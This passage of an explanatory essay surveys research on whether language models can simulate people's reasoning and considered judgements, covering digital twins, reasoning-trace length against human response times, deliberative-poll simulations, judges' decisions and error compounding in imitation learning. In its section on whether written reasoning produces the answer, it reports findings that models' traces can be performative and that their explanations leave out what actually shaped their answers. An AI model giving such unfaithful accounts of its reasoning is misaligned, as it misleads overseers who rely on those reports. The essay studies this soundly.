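Learning from past judgements did help. Ye and colleagues fitted a small formula to 574 other real calls, combining the person's questionnaire and past ratings with the twin's answers to questions such as whether it had felt liked. Applied to the simulated conversations, the formula predicted, with a correlation of 0.38, how much a pair would like each other. It also identified who liked the other more in about 61% of pairs, but it did equally well without the twin's answers, so that improvement came from the person's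 own record. Each person had only one to three past ratings, and the twins all ran on one open model with 27 billion weights, so the twin's own judgement might contribute more with a longer record or a stronger model.

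## Whether models follow the course of human reasoning

The comparisons so far have been between people's answers and models' answers. A *reasoning model* allows a closer comparison, because its developers train it to write out its working before it answers. This text, called the *trace*, can run to thousands of tokens. Researchers can compare its length with the time people take on the same problem, and its content with the reasons people give.

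### Response times and reasoning tokens

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems of seven types, including sums, intuitive reasoning and puzzles about how one coloured grid turns into another. They timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on the problem, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between people's times and DeepSeek-R1's token counts was 0.57 on average within a problem type, and 0.97 across the averages for the seven types.

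Although the 0.97 is higher, it is weaker evidence than the 0.57, because it rests on seven points and most systems would need longer for a grid puzzle than for a sum. The length of the problems could account for some of the 0.57, since people take longer to read a long problem and a model may write more about it.

Arthur (2026) removed the effect of length in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. 120 people read the beginning and end of short stories and picked the better of two explanations for what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The two explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the second is the correct answer. Arthur chose these puzzles because nothing in their form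 indicates how hard they are. With a formal logic problem, a model might have learned which forms usually have long solutions.

Across the 160 puzzles, people's times correlated with length at 0.67, so controlling for length was necessary. With that control, the correlation between people's times and the models' token counts ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest correlation, which accounts for about 35% of the remaining variation in people's times that isn't noise. Some of the shortfall is due to noise in the models, since averaging 25 runs of a smaller version raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. But DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur told to think step by step, reached 0.20, and its reasoning counterpart R1 reached 0.33, a difference that could be chance. Training a model to reason may therefore account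 for only part of its resemblance to people.

### Why shared difficulty isn't a shared method

Suppose one person adds 38 + 47 column by column and carries a one, while another adds 40 + 47 and takes away 2. Both need longer than they do for 31 + 42, which needs no carrying and gives little reason to round. Over a page of sums, their times will correlate well even though they use different methods, because the correlation requires only that the same sums be hard for both methods.

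De Varda and colleagues seem to accept this. Hu and Wang report that De Varda's group has since defended its result as a finding about how demanding the problems are, without claiming that people and models use the same procedure.

More detailed patterns can rule out some of the alternatives. Hu and Wang compared harder and easier sums of several kinds, and in 47 of 48 comparisons their two models wrote more tokens for the harder ones. People were slower on sums with a carry when the numbers were written in digits, but not clearly slower when the numbers were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar pattern. A model that only wrote more about longer problems wouldn't show this pattern, since 38 + 47 is no longer than 31 + 42. But the person who rounds would slow down on the same sums, so this result doesn't show which method the model used either.

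A stronger test is to change the trace and see what happens to the answer. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and, in one condition, removed them altogether. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. If the tokens helped the model as thinking time helps people, removing them should have lowered its accuracy. But these problems are easy for strong models (R1 gets about 97% of them right, and people about 86%), so the traces may be unnecessary here and still matter on harder problems. Vankov and colleagues also didn't run the matching experiment of making people answer immediately.

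One suggestion is that models use more tokens on problems that take people longer just because harder problems come with longer solutions in their training data. But there is evidence against the simplest version of this. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to copy R1's traces. R1's token counts correlated with people's times at 0.64, so the smaller models had learned from solutions that tended to be longer where people were slower. Yet their own token counts correlated with people's times at only 0.34, compared with 0.53 for the same models without this training. Their accuracy was higher with the training, at 90% instead of 86%.

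Copying a reasoner's written steps evidently doesn't ensure that a model will distribute its effort as the reasoner does. *Performative Thinking?*, which studied models trained from scratch on worked solutions, also describes the link between trace length and problem difficulty as brittle.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Removing a trace is a crude intervention. In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, looked for the point at which a model's answer becomes settled. Researchers trained a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts which multiple-choice answer the model will eventually give. They compared the probe with a second language model that saw only the text written so far.

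On fairly easy general-knowledge questions, the probe could often identify the final answer at the very start of the trace, long before the second model could. In one history question, the probe was already confident while R1 was still writing that it needed to recall the term and going through each option several times. On difficult science questions, both predictors started out poor and improved together, which suggests that the text followed the computation more closely there. Cutting R1 off once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions, with about 97% of the original accuracy, and 33% on the harder ones, with no loss of accuracy.

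This helps explain Vankov and colleagues' result. On problems that a model finds easy, the network can reach an answer before it writes much of the trace. The trace's length may still correlate with people's thinking time, but in those cases it can't measure the work that produced the answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that traces do influence models' answers, but that the models' explanations omit this influence. So a model's explanation can be wrong because it describes steps that made no difference to the answer or because it leaves out steps that did.

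### The reasons people give

People's explanations have the same weakness. The elaborate account that Hoffman's psychologist gave of judging sociability may be an example. Psychologists try to limit the problem with *think-aloud protocols*, in which people say whatever passes through their minds while they work. In *Protocol Analysis*, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that such reports are more trustworthy than explanations given afterwards, because a person who is only voicing thoughts doesn't have to construct a justification. But the method captures only what the person is attending to.

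A think-aloud protocol is the closest human counterpart to a model's reasoning trace, and comparing the two could reveal differences that token counts don't show. For example, The Decoder describes an analysis of more than 170,000 traces from open models, which found that the models relied on simple default strategies as tasks got harder. People have default strategies too, so the comparison needs protocols from people struggling with the same tasks.

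Explanations that people give after a decision can also be informative. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people choose between gambles in 20 problems and then write briefly about how and why they had chosen. A language model checked each report for 47 possible reasons, such as avoiding the worst outcome. In 95% of cases, the reasons it found pointed to the gamble the person had chosen.

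That figure alone can't separate real reasons from rationalisations, because an invented justification would also fit the choice. More persuasively, Fuławka and colleagues used the overall pattern of reasons to predict choices that hadn't gone into the model, and did at least as well as prospect theory. The reports therefore contained information that carries over to other choices. The reasons also varied more from problem to problem than from person to person, so a model has to learn when people switch reasons as well as which ones a given person favours.

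### Predicting a change of mind

A person's reasoning should also show in how they respond to new considerations. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on this idea. Its final dataset covers 54 people who filled in questionnaires and talked to a chatbot about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning (the rules on what may be built where). The chatbot asked follow-up questions to bring out the reasons behind each view.

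The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a model reads part of the interview and predicts the person's current views, such as whether they think more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. In the second, it predicts how the person's opinion would change if, say, the operators kept footage for only two days and checked it only after an incident. It predicts the new opinion on a scale from 1 to 10 and the importance of each reason on a scale from 1 to 5, and near misses count as correct.

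These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Basis of the prediction | Current views | Views after new information |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| The person's interview and survey answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's material on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The last row comes from only 13 people. Other models did somewhat better, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with about 77% on current views and 69% on changed ones, but always giving the most common answer would score 66% and 58%. Longer interviews seemed to help a little with current views and made almost no difference to changed ones.

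The models' main difficulty was recognising that a view had changed at all, and they tended to predict that people's opinions had stayed the same. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether a view had changed only 49% of the time, but it was right about the direction of a change 89% of the time.

When GPT-4o received someone else's interview on the same topic, its score on changed views fell to 39.3%, so it does use what the particular person said. Li and colleagues conclude from the drop between topics that the models match the question to related remarks instead of capturing how the person reasons. They may be right, but it is also possible that an interview about cameras contains little information about someone's views on zoning, and that a person who had heard only that interview would fail too. Scores from human predictors with the same transcripts would help to decide between the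 two explanations.

The changes of mind were also hypothetical. Participants reported how the new information would affect their opinion, which people may misjudge. A model could fail the benchmark and still predict what participants would think after living with the cameras for a year, although the results give no evidence that it would.

### When a twin gives similar reasons

If a digital twin reaches its answers by reasoning as the person does, it should be more accurate when its reasons resemble theirs. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. They interviewed 293 American homeowners about windows and doors, built a twin of each, and had the homeowners and twins rate advertisements, rank marketing claims and explain their answers. Another language model then scored how similar each twin's explanation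 was to its homeowner's, from 0 (entirely different reasoning) to 4 (the same logic and priorities).

Each additional point of similarity was associated with ratings that were 0.085 more accurate on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a large difference for this study, where adding the interview to a twin's background facts raised accuracy by less than 0.02. For rankings, the associated gain was 0.34 on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). The analysis controlled for how much of the person's reasoning could be traced to the interview, so the gains don't just reflect better information.

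However, the explanations were given together with the ratings. If a person and a twin both dislike an advertisement, both will explain what is wrong with it, and their explanations will look similar for that reason alone. The agreement in ratings could therefore produce the similarity in reasoning, or the reverse. It is also uncertain what the language model's similarity score measures, because it had no clear relation to a second measure based on the overall meaning of the two texts. To find out whether the reasons matter, researchers could give a twin the person's reasons for judging one advertisement, then test the twin on another advertisement where those reasons lead to a different rating.

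Deng and colleagues also noticed that people tended to react quickly and intuitively, especially to images and videos, while the twins deliberated. Even when a twin and a person give a brochure the same rating, the twin may have weighed its merits when the person did not.

### Characteristic mistakes

Wrong answers can reveal more about a method than right ones, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Arthur found that people and models had trouble with the same stories. People were right 82.5% of the time on the puzzles that R1 solved and 47.8% of the time on the ones it got wrong. But each puzzle had only two options, so everyone who got it wrong gave the same answer. And when people split almost evenly, the puzzle may be ambiguous or the official answer doubtful, which would make it hard for any reader, whatever their method.

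Simulating the child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger is a better test. For 403 − 158, the child writes 355 instead of 245, an answer hardly anyone would reach by accident. A faithful simulation should also give 355, but it should get 68 − 25 right, because the faulty rule works when no borrowing is needed. If the child sometimes remembers to borrow, the model should produce the same mix of right and wrong answers. After a lesson on borrowing, both should improve. The model could fail here by keeping the old error, as the models in HugAgent kept old opinions, or by dropping it at the first hint.

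By default, current assistants often don't make the errors they would need to reproduce to imitate human reasoning. The Wason selection task is a standard example. In its classic form, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people have to decide which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many people pick A and 4. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) reports that 19% of people answered a modified version correctly in English, compared with 85% for ChatGPT, 98% for Claude and 100% for Gemini.

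In Russian, ChatGPT scored 45% and people scored 49%. These similar scores don't show whether ChatGPT chose the same wrong cards as people, which is needed to compare their reasoning.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) had already found that human errors appeared in OpenAI's earlier models as the models grew, then disappeared in ChatGPT. Like Yudkowsky's actress, an assistant may still be able to predict a mistake it doesn't make, particularly if the prompt describes the faulty rule. A general description of the person doesn't seem to be enough, judging by Zhang and Ma's twins.

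Some apparent mistakes in human reasoning also come from steps that a model leaves out. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could be responsible. Learning that it rained should make the sprinkler less likely, but people typically lower their estimate too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* found that most models don't share this tendency and follow the rules of probability more closely. People seemed to be allowing for causes that the problem didn't mention. If so, a model that copied only their final estimates would miss this reasoning, and would give the wrong estimate when a new problem ruled out hidden causes.

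Not every lapse in a model, though, is a sign that it reasons unlike people. When a model does worse after a change of subject matter, critics often conclude that it is only matching patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people such tests as well, and argue that everyday human reasoning also relies on pattern matching.

### Training on inferred states of mind

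Most methods for simulating a person train or prompt a model to produce the person's responses directly. In *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a description of the person's state of mind, including their stance, their emotion and how they tend to communicate, and then writes a reply based on it. The training rewards descriptions that fit the reply the real person gave. Wu and colleagues report that this works better than training a model to imitate replies directly, which mostly teaches it surface features such as style.

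But the states are inferred from the replies, so Hoffman's objection applies to them as well. "Fine, do what you like" could come from someone who is irritated or from someone who doesn't care, so a description of either state would fit the reply. The person's next few replies might show which description is right, because an irritated person will probably respond differently to an apology than someone who doesn't care.

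Writing down the person's state at least gives experimenters a description they can change, like the judge's notes. If replacing "irritated" with "indifferent" changed the model's response to the apology, that would show the response depends partly on the description. The experimenters would still have to ask the person, or watch what the person did next, to find out whether the description was true.

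## Predicting judgements that people reach after deliberation

Most of the human answers in the studies so far took seconds or minutes, but many important judgements take much longer. A juror may hear evidence for weeks before voting, and a doctor may order several tests before recommending a treatment. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) calls a judgement *fast* if it takes about 30 seconds or less, and *slow* if it may involve lengthy reasoning, research or discussion. The study, a joint project of the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, was an early attempt to predict slow judgements.

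### Three targets

In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a 2017 talk about the project, Evans imagines Alice judging Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the size of the Massachusetts government as governor. She gives the claim a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 25% after nine minutes, and 0% after research that might take five days.

Each of these figures is an answer Alice gives after a set time, and researchers could record any of them. Her *considered judgement* is the one she would reach if she reflected under good conditions, whether or not she ever does. Good conditions might include reliable sources, critics who point out her mistakes and as much time as she wants. If she spent the five days with biased sources, even her last answer might not be her considered judgement.

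Whether the Massachusetts government really shrank doesn't depend on Alice, and hopefully her judgement gets closer to the truth as she learns more. But her considered judgement about whether her town should build a stadium may differ from Bob's because they want different things. Evans gives this as a reason for predicting the person's judgement instead of the truth, since the project was ultimately about judgements that depend on preferences.

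### Using fast judgements to predict slow ones

Suppose a student wants a video lecture for a thesis. A website can easily record which lectures people click on or like, but the student would rather have the opinion of someone who has checked the lecturer's sources. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* estimates that one such judgement could take five hours, so a million would take five million hours.

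Evans and colleagues wanted to collect a few slow judgements and many fast ones. If a question is very easy or hopelessly hard for someone, extra time changes their answer little, so the fast answer can replace the slow one. A model that learned to recognise such questions would need slow judgements mainly for the rest. The researchers were also motivated by AI safety, and argue that building an AI to decide as a human would is promising only if it imitates people's slow judgements.

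The study used two tasks, and people answered both with probabilities. In Fermi comparisons, they estimated whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a political statement was true and could search the web. Professional fact-checkers provided the correct answers for this task.

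Participants gave a first answer to each Fermi question within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise it and a further 180 seconds to revise it again. The periods for Politifact were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A "slow" judgement therefore took at most about four minutes for Fermi questions and eight for Politifact, and participants could stop sooner. In total, 619 people gave 18,577 Fermi judgements and 594 people gave 7,974 Politifact judgements.

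Write h(q, u, t) for the probability that person u gives on question q at time t, where t is 0, 1 or 2 for the fast, medium and slow judgement. An algorithm produces a prediction ĥ(q, u, 2) of the slow judgement, and its score is the mean squared error

(1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

over the set T of question–person pairs in the test. Lower is better, and the correct answer doesn't appear in the formula. To imitate a shortage of slow judgements, the researchers also hid all but about 3% of them from the algorithms during training. These are the main results:

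| Prediction | Fermi | Fermi, 3% of slow judgements | Politifact | Politifact, 3% of slow judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matching patterns across people and questions (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| The true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
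| People's average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The best methods did better than always guessing 50%, though not by much on Politifact. Hiding nearly all the slow judgements made the predictions only slightly worse. But the fast and slow judgements were so similar that replacing one with the other was bound to make little difference, so this is weak evidence that fast judgements can substitute for slow ones.

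### Why the truth predicted people badly

The most informative result is for what Evans and colleagues call the "Clairvoyant" model, which is given the true answer to every question and predicts that everyone knows it. It scored much worse than always guessing 50%.

An adult blue whale typically weighs over 100,000 kg, so the statement that it weighs less than 50,000 kg is false. Suppose Priya pictures a whale as a few dozen elephants, estimates about 40,000 kg, and gives the statement a 60% chance of being true. Tom remembers reading that blue whales weigh more than 100 tonnes and gives it 5%. The Clairvoyant model predicts 0% for both because the statement is false. Its squared error is 0.36 for Priya and almost zero for Tom, or 0.18 on average. Predicting 50% for both would give an average of only 0.11. The Clairvoyant model does worse because it uses the whale's actual weight and has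 no information about how Priya reached her estimate.

The Clairvoyant model, which predicts the truth, has a lower error than guessing 50% only if people give the true answer a probability above 75% on average. If someone gives the true answer a probability of s, the model's error is (1 − s)² and the error of guessing 50% is (s − 0.5)², so the model's error is larger by 0.75 − s. The published errors imply that the average probability was about 67% for Fermi and 65% for Politifact.

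The truth does help when a model also has information about how far people lean towards it. The method in the last row of the table predicts the average answer people give to true statements if the statement is true, and to false statements if it is false. For Priya and Tom that might be 33%, which has an average error of 0.08. On Politifact, this method did better than any that lacked the truth. On Fermi questions, other people's answers to the same question were more useful than the truth, presumably because they also show how hard the question is and which way people tend to err.

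Current language models encode far more facts than the 2018 algorithms did, so they may repeat the Clairvoyant model's mistake. Zhang and Ma's digital twins made this mistake when they gave the exact number of African countries, which the people they imitated would have had to guess.

### Why the dataset failed

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, partly because the slow judgements were only slightly more accurate than the fast ones. They recommend tasks that require people to do more research, where each extra bit of work improves the answer a little.

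Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise. The most accurate two-thirds of participants may all have been equally good, and at least half the participants answered five questions or fewer. An algorithm therefore had little chance to learn, for example, that one participant knows a lot about science and another about sport.

Finally, the algorithms couldn't make use of the questions' content. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language models of the time to learn which ones people would find hard. Today's models can read a question and judge its difficulty without such training, so this problem is probably much smaller now. The other two problems are in the human data and would affect a better model too.

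The researchers also started a third task, in which scientists rated how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own research. The task involved preferences as well as facts, but too few volunteers took part.

### Opinions after a deliberative poll

In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a representative group of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. The two surveys give researchers a real change of opinion to compare with a model's.

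One such poll, America in One Room, brought 526 US voters together in 2019. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave language models 13 facts about each voter, such as party, age and income, and had the models answer the survey as that voter, with and without the briefing on policy. They knew of no earlier benchmark that tested whether models revise opinions as people do. The starkest results came from five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether they know enough. These are the changes in hostility on a scale from 0 to 10:

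| | Change |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people, DeepSeek hardly moved, and the other three models moved five to seven times as far as people did. Wali and Tayyab suggest that the models rely on stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, moving in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47.

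A control experiment complicates this explanation. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility toward Republicans still fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's answers. These articles give no reason to view Republicans more favorably, so more than half of the change in Gemini's answers with the briefing may have come from having any article in the prompt.

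The comparison is also uneven, because the voters questioned experts and talked to each other as well as reading the briefing. Letting the models read each other's replies cut GPT-5.1's error but made Gemini's answers change 18 times as much as people's did.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) simulated the discussions too, using a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Of the panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at first, 59.3% after studying the arguments, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

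The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. With each of six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, the simulation ended with a majority for *halting* construction. The share in favour of resuming was 10 to 29 points below the real panel's. A prediction that simply repeated the panel's first survey would have been off by about two points.

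When the researchers asked them directly, all six models could recall that the real panel had recommended resuming. Like the Clairvoyant model, they had the right answer to a factual question but still predicted people badly.

Jang and colleagues reran the debates without letting the simulated citizens see what the others wrote. The final shares differed from those of the ordinary debates by at most nine points, so most of the shift didn't depend on seeing other participants' arguments. In another test, they showed each simulated citizen an argument against its current position and varied only the stated source. With GPT-6 Sol, 93% switched sides when the argument was attributed to their own previous turn, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. There are no human figures for this test, but it would be surprising if a label mattered so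 much to people.

The real panel's percentages stayed steady, but many members changed their answers. The undecided share fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end, so about a third of the panel must have settled on a side. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) likewise found, in three large deliberative polls, that people changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. Jang and colleagues couldn't check whether their simulations got these individual changes right, because the organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys.

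Their debates were also much less substantial than three days of discussion with experts and moderators, and the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Richer profiles might also help, as they did with Park's twins. In both studies, the models had to play the participants. A model that plays them badly might still forecast well if researchers gave it the first survey and asked it to predict the second.

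### Verdicts and reviews

Judges' decisions can differ from the correct answer even more than human answers to the Fermi questions do. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated, with language models, an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Kansas law would limit the injured woman's compensation to $250,000, while Nebraska law would give her the full $750,000. The judges followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, 52% of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it every time.

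The models were deciding the case themselves rather than predicting the judges' decisions. Used as predictions, their answers would have been right only 52% of the time. Always predicting Nebraska law would have been right 69% of the time, apparently because many judges disliked limiting a badly injured person's compensation. These judges were not necessarily wrong. Many of them had to apply a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, and Posner and Saran think the standard may have left them free to depart from the expected answer.

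Posner and Saran's earlier study of the war-crimes appeal did test prediction directly. They asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, and it answered 17 or 18 in all four versions of the case. The real judges upheld it 40% of the time in one version and 100% in another, although only about eight judges saw each version. GPT-4o came no closer to the judges when asked for a prediction than when asked for a decision. The average gap in the share upholding the conviction was 0.23 for predictions and 0.21 for decisions. Telling GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges didn't make it respond to sympathy either. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may predict judges' decisions better.

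Several language models wouldn't necessarily reproduce the disagreement among judges. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed 32 models and 15 Supreme Court justices on the same scale according to their answers in real cases, and the models clustered more tightly than the justices. Past verdicts can help, as they did for the French appeal judges, but a model can learn a judge's leanings from them without reproducing how the judge deliberates.

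*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that simulated jurors show some patterns known from legal psychology, such as early impressions that are hard to change. It used a simplified trial in which the defendant's speech replaced testimony and cross-examination. Reproducing jurors' general tendencies is a much weaker achievement than predicting a particular jury's decision.

In peer review, by contrast, discussion between models has made their judgements more accurate. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from different companies rate 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had rejected half of them and selected the other half for oral presentation. The models rated each paper alone, discussed it in short messages until they agreed, and then rated it again.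 Their agreed ratings were closer to the human verdict than the average of their first ratings. The same procedure improved their estimates of how many discs were in a jar.

Discussion between three copies of one model brought no such improvement. This may be relevant to the Korean simulation, where all six citizens in a debate ran on the same model, though they had different profiles.

But these experiments tested whether discussion makes models more accurate, not whether models deliberate as people do. They used the human verdict on a paper as the correct answer, and the models could have moved towards it for reasons that no reviewer considered. To test imitation, researchers would need reviewers' scores from before and after discussion, and would have to check whether the arguments that changed those scores also changed the models' scores. Evans and colleagues noted that the review datasets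 of 2018 didn't even record whether a reviewer had spent ten minutes or two hours on a paper.

### Why there are no records of considered judgement

All of these records end because people ran out of time, whether after four minutes on a Fermi question or three days on the nuclear reactors. None contains a judgement that someone reached after reflecting as much as they wanted.

Even Evans's project had to use substitutes for the judgements people reach after long deliberation. The 2017 talk defined the target as Alice's judgement after long research, but took its labels from professional fact-checkers, who had more time but might judge differently from Alice. The 2018 study used answers from the people whose judgements it was trying to predict, but they gave those answers after only a few minutes.

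A model also cannot safely predict someone's later judgements by extending the trend in their early answers. In another of Evans's imagined examples, Alice has to judge whether "the Keynesian response is right". She answers 50% after 20 seconds and again after nine minutes, but 20% after long research. A model that had seen only her answers from the first nine minutes would have no trend from which to predict the drop.

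More money would solve part of the problem. Researchers could pay a thousand people to spend a week on one question and record their answers along the way. But the researchers would have to decide which books to provide, which critics to invite and when to stop, and two sensible sets of choices might lead Alice to different conclusions. They could check which conclusion was true if the question were factual, but if it were about what she values, I don't see what they could check against, except perhaps what Alice thinks after seeing both conclusions.

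A model that predicts considered judgements is therefore always subject to *distribution shift*, meaning that the cases it is used on differ from the cases it was trained on. The closest available test is to train it on what people think after an hour and check whether it can predict what they think after a week. Success would be some reason to trust its predictions of what people would think after a year of reflection, though even small errors might add up over that long.

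## How small errors grow over long reasoning

Suppose Alice would need a thousand steps of thought to decide whether her town should build a stadium, and a model takes those steps in her place. At each step, the model has a 1% chance of departing from what she would have thought. If the departures are independent, the chance that it makes none is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) over the first 100 steps and about 0.004% over all 1,000.

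A departure from Alice's reasoning doesn't always change the decision. The model might consider the noise before the cost, where Alice would do the reverse, and still reach the same decision. Alice herself wouldn't have the same thousand thoughts if she made the decision again. The damage depends on how a departure affects the later steps, and especially on whether the model can recover from it.

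### Leaving the recorded path

A model that imitates a person has trouble recovering from mistakes if its training data doesn't show how the person would recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a person's laps. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Recording more laps didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were very similar and contained little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, and the imitator often got stuck right in front of them.

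The same could happen in a chain of thought. If the model misreads the stadium's cost by a factor of ten, its next step has to follow a thought that appears nowhere in Alice's records. Centaur predicted people's next choices well, but when it played games alone it sometimes kept repeating its own bad choices, possibly because of the same problem.

An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell limits the damage. Let ε be the chance that the imitator makes a mistake in a situation the expert would reach. In the worst case, a single mistake makes every later step wrong as well. Step t is then wrong with a probability of at most tε, and adding this up over T steps gives roughly T²ε/2. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the total extra cost is T²ε, and in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of T. Here is the expected number of wrong steps if ε is 0.01%:

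| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model recovers immediately | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The model never recovers | 0.5 | 48 |
| Ross and Bagnell's bound | 1 | 100 |

In Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the imitator drives and the expert provides the correct steering for each situation the imitator reaches. The researchers then add these corrections to the training data and retrain the imitator. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

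With DAgger, the bound becomes about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T, but if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. DAgger's ε is measured on the situations the imitator gets into, so it is small only if the imitator can learn the expert's corrections.

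To apply DAgger to reasoning, researchers would show Alice the model's chain of thought at various points and ask what she would think next. She might answer that she would check the cost again, which is the kind of step her own records lack. But she would have to read long chains of the model's reasoning, and she couldn't correct a mistake she didn't notice.

### What log loss can avoid

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training on log loss, as developers of language models do, can avoid the quadratic growth without corrections. The log losses of the steps add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole session, so minimising them fits the model to complete sessions.

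For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, this limits the share of sessions in which the model departs at all. The limit depends on the number of recorded sessions, n, but not on their length. A departure can cost at most T, one unit for each step, which gives

extra cost ≤ 8T · log(2|Π| / η) / n

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce and η is the chance that the guarantee fails. The extra cost now grows with T instead of T².

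One condition is that the expert's exact behaviour must be among the models that training could produce. Another is that the model uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. If the weights differ between steps, log |Π| can grow with T, and the quadratic growth returns.

The expert must also be consistent, and people are not. If the expert's choices vary at random and a single choice can make a large difference to the total, the number of recorded sessions needed can again grow with T², the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues prove that corrections from the expert can't remove this difficulty in general.

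Experiments by Foster and colleagues illustrate the first condition. When networks imitated a walking figure or a player of an Atari game, longer sessions didn't increase the error much. But the error grew with length when a network had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues say this is because longer series require a more complex network. Deciding about a stadium is probably more like closing brackets than like walking, since a late step may depend on something Alice thought hundreds of steps earlier.

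In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study the case where no available model matches the target exactly. Next-token training can then select a model whose error grows with sequence length, even if another available model comes close to the target over whole sequences. More data wouldn't prevent this. Every training objective that adds up scores for individual steps has this weakness, including those that use an expert's corrections. A known method can avoid it in principle by comparing whole sequences, but it requires an impractical amount of computation.

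Probably no current model could match Alice exactly. Her brain changes as she learns during a week of reflection, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed as it writes, so whatever it learns has to fit into the text it can read. A model trained on much longer records might learn to imitate her learning too, but people disagree about whether that is feasible.

### A bound on the whole chain

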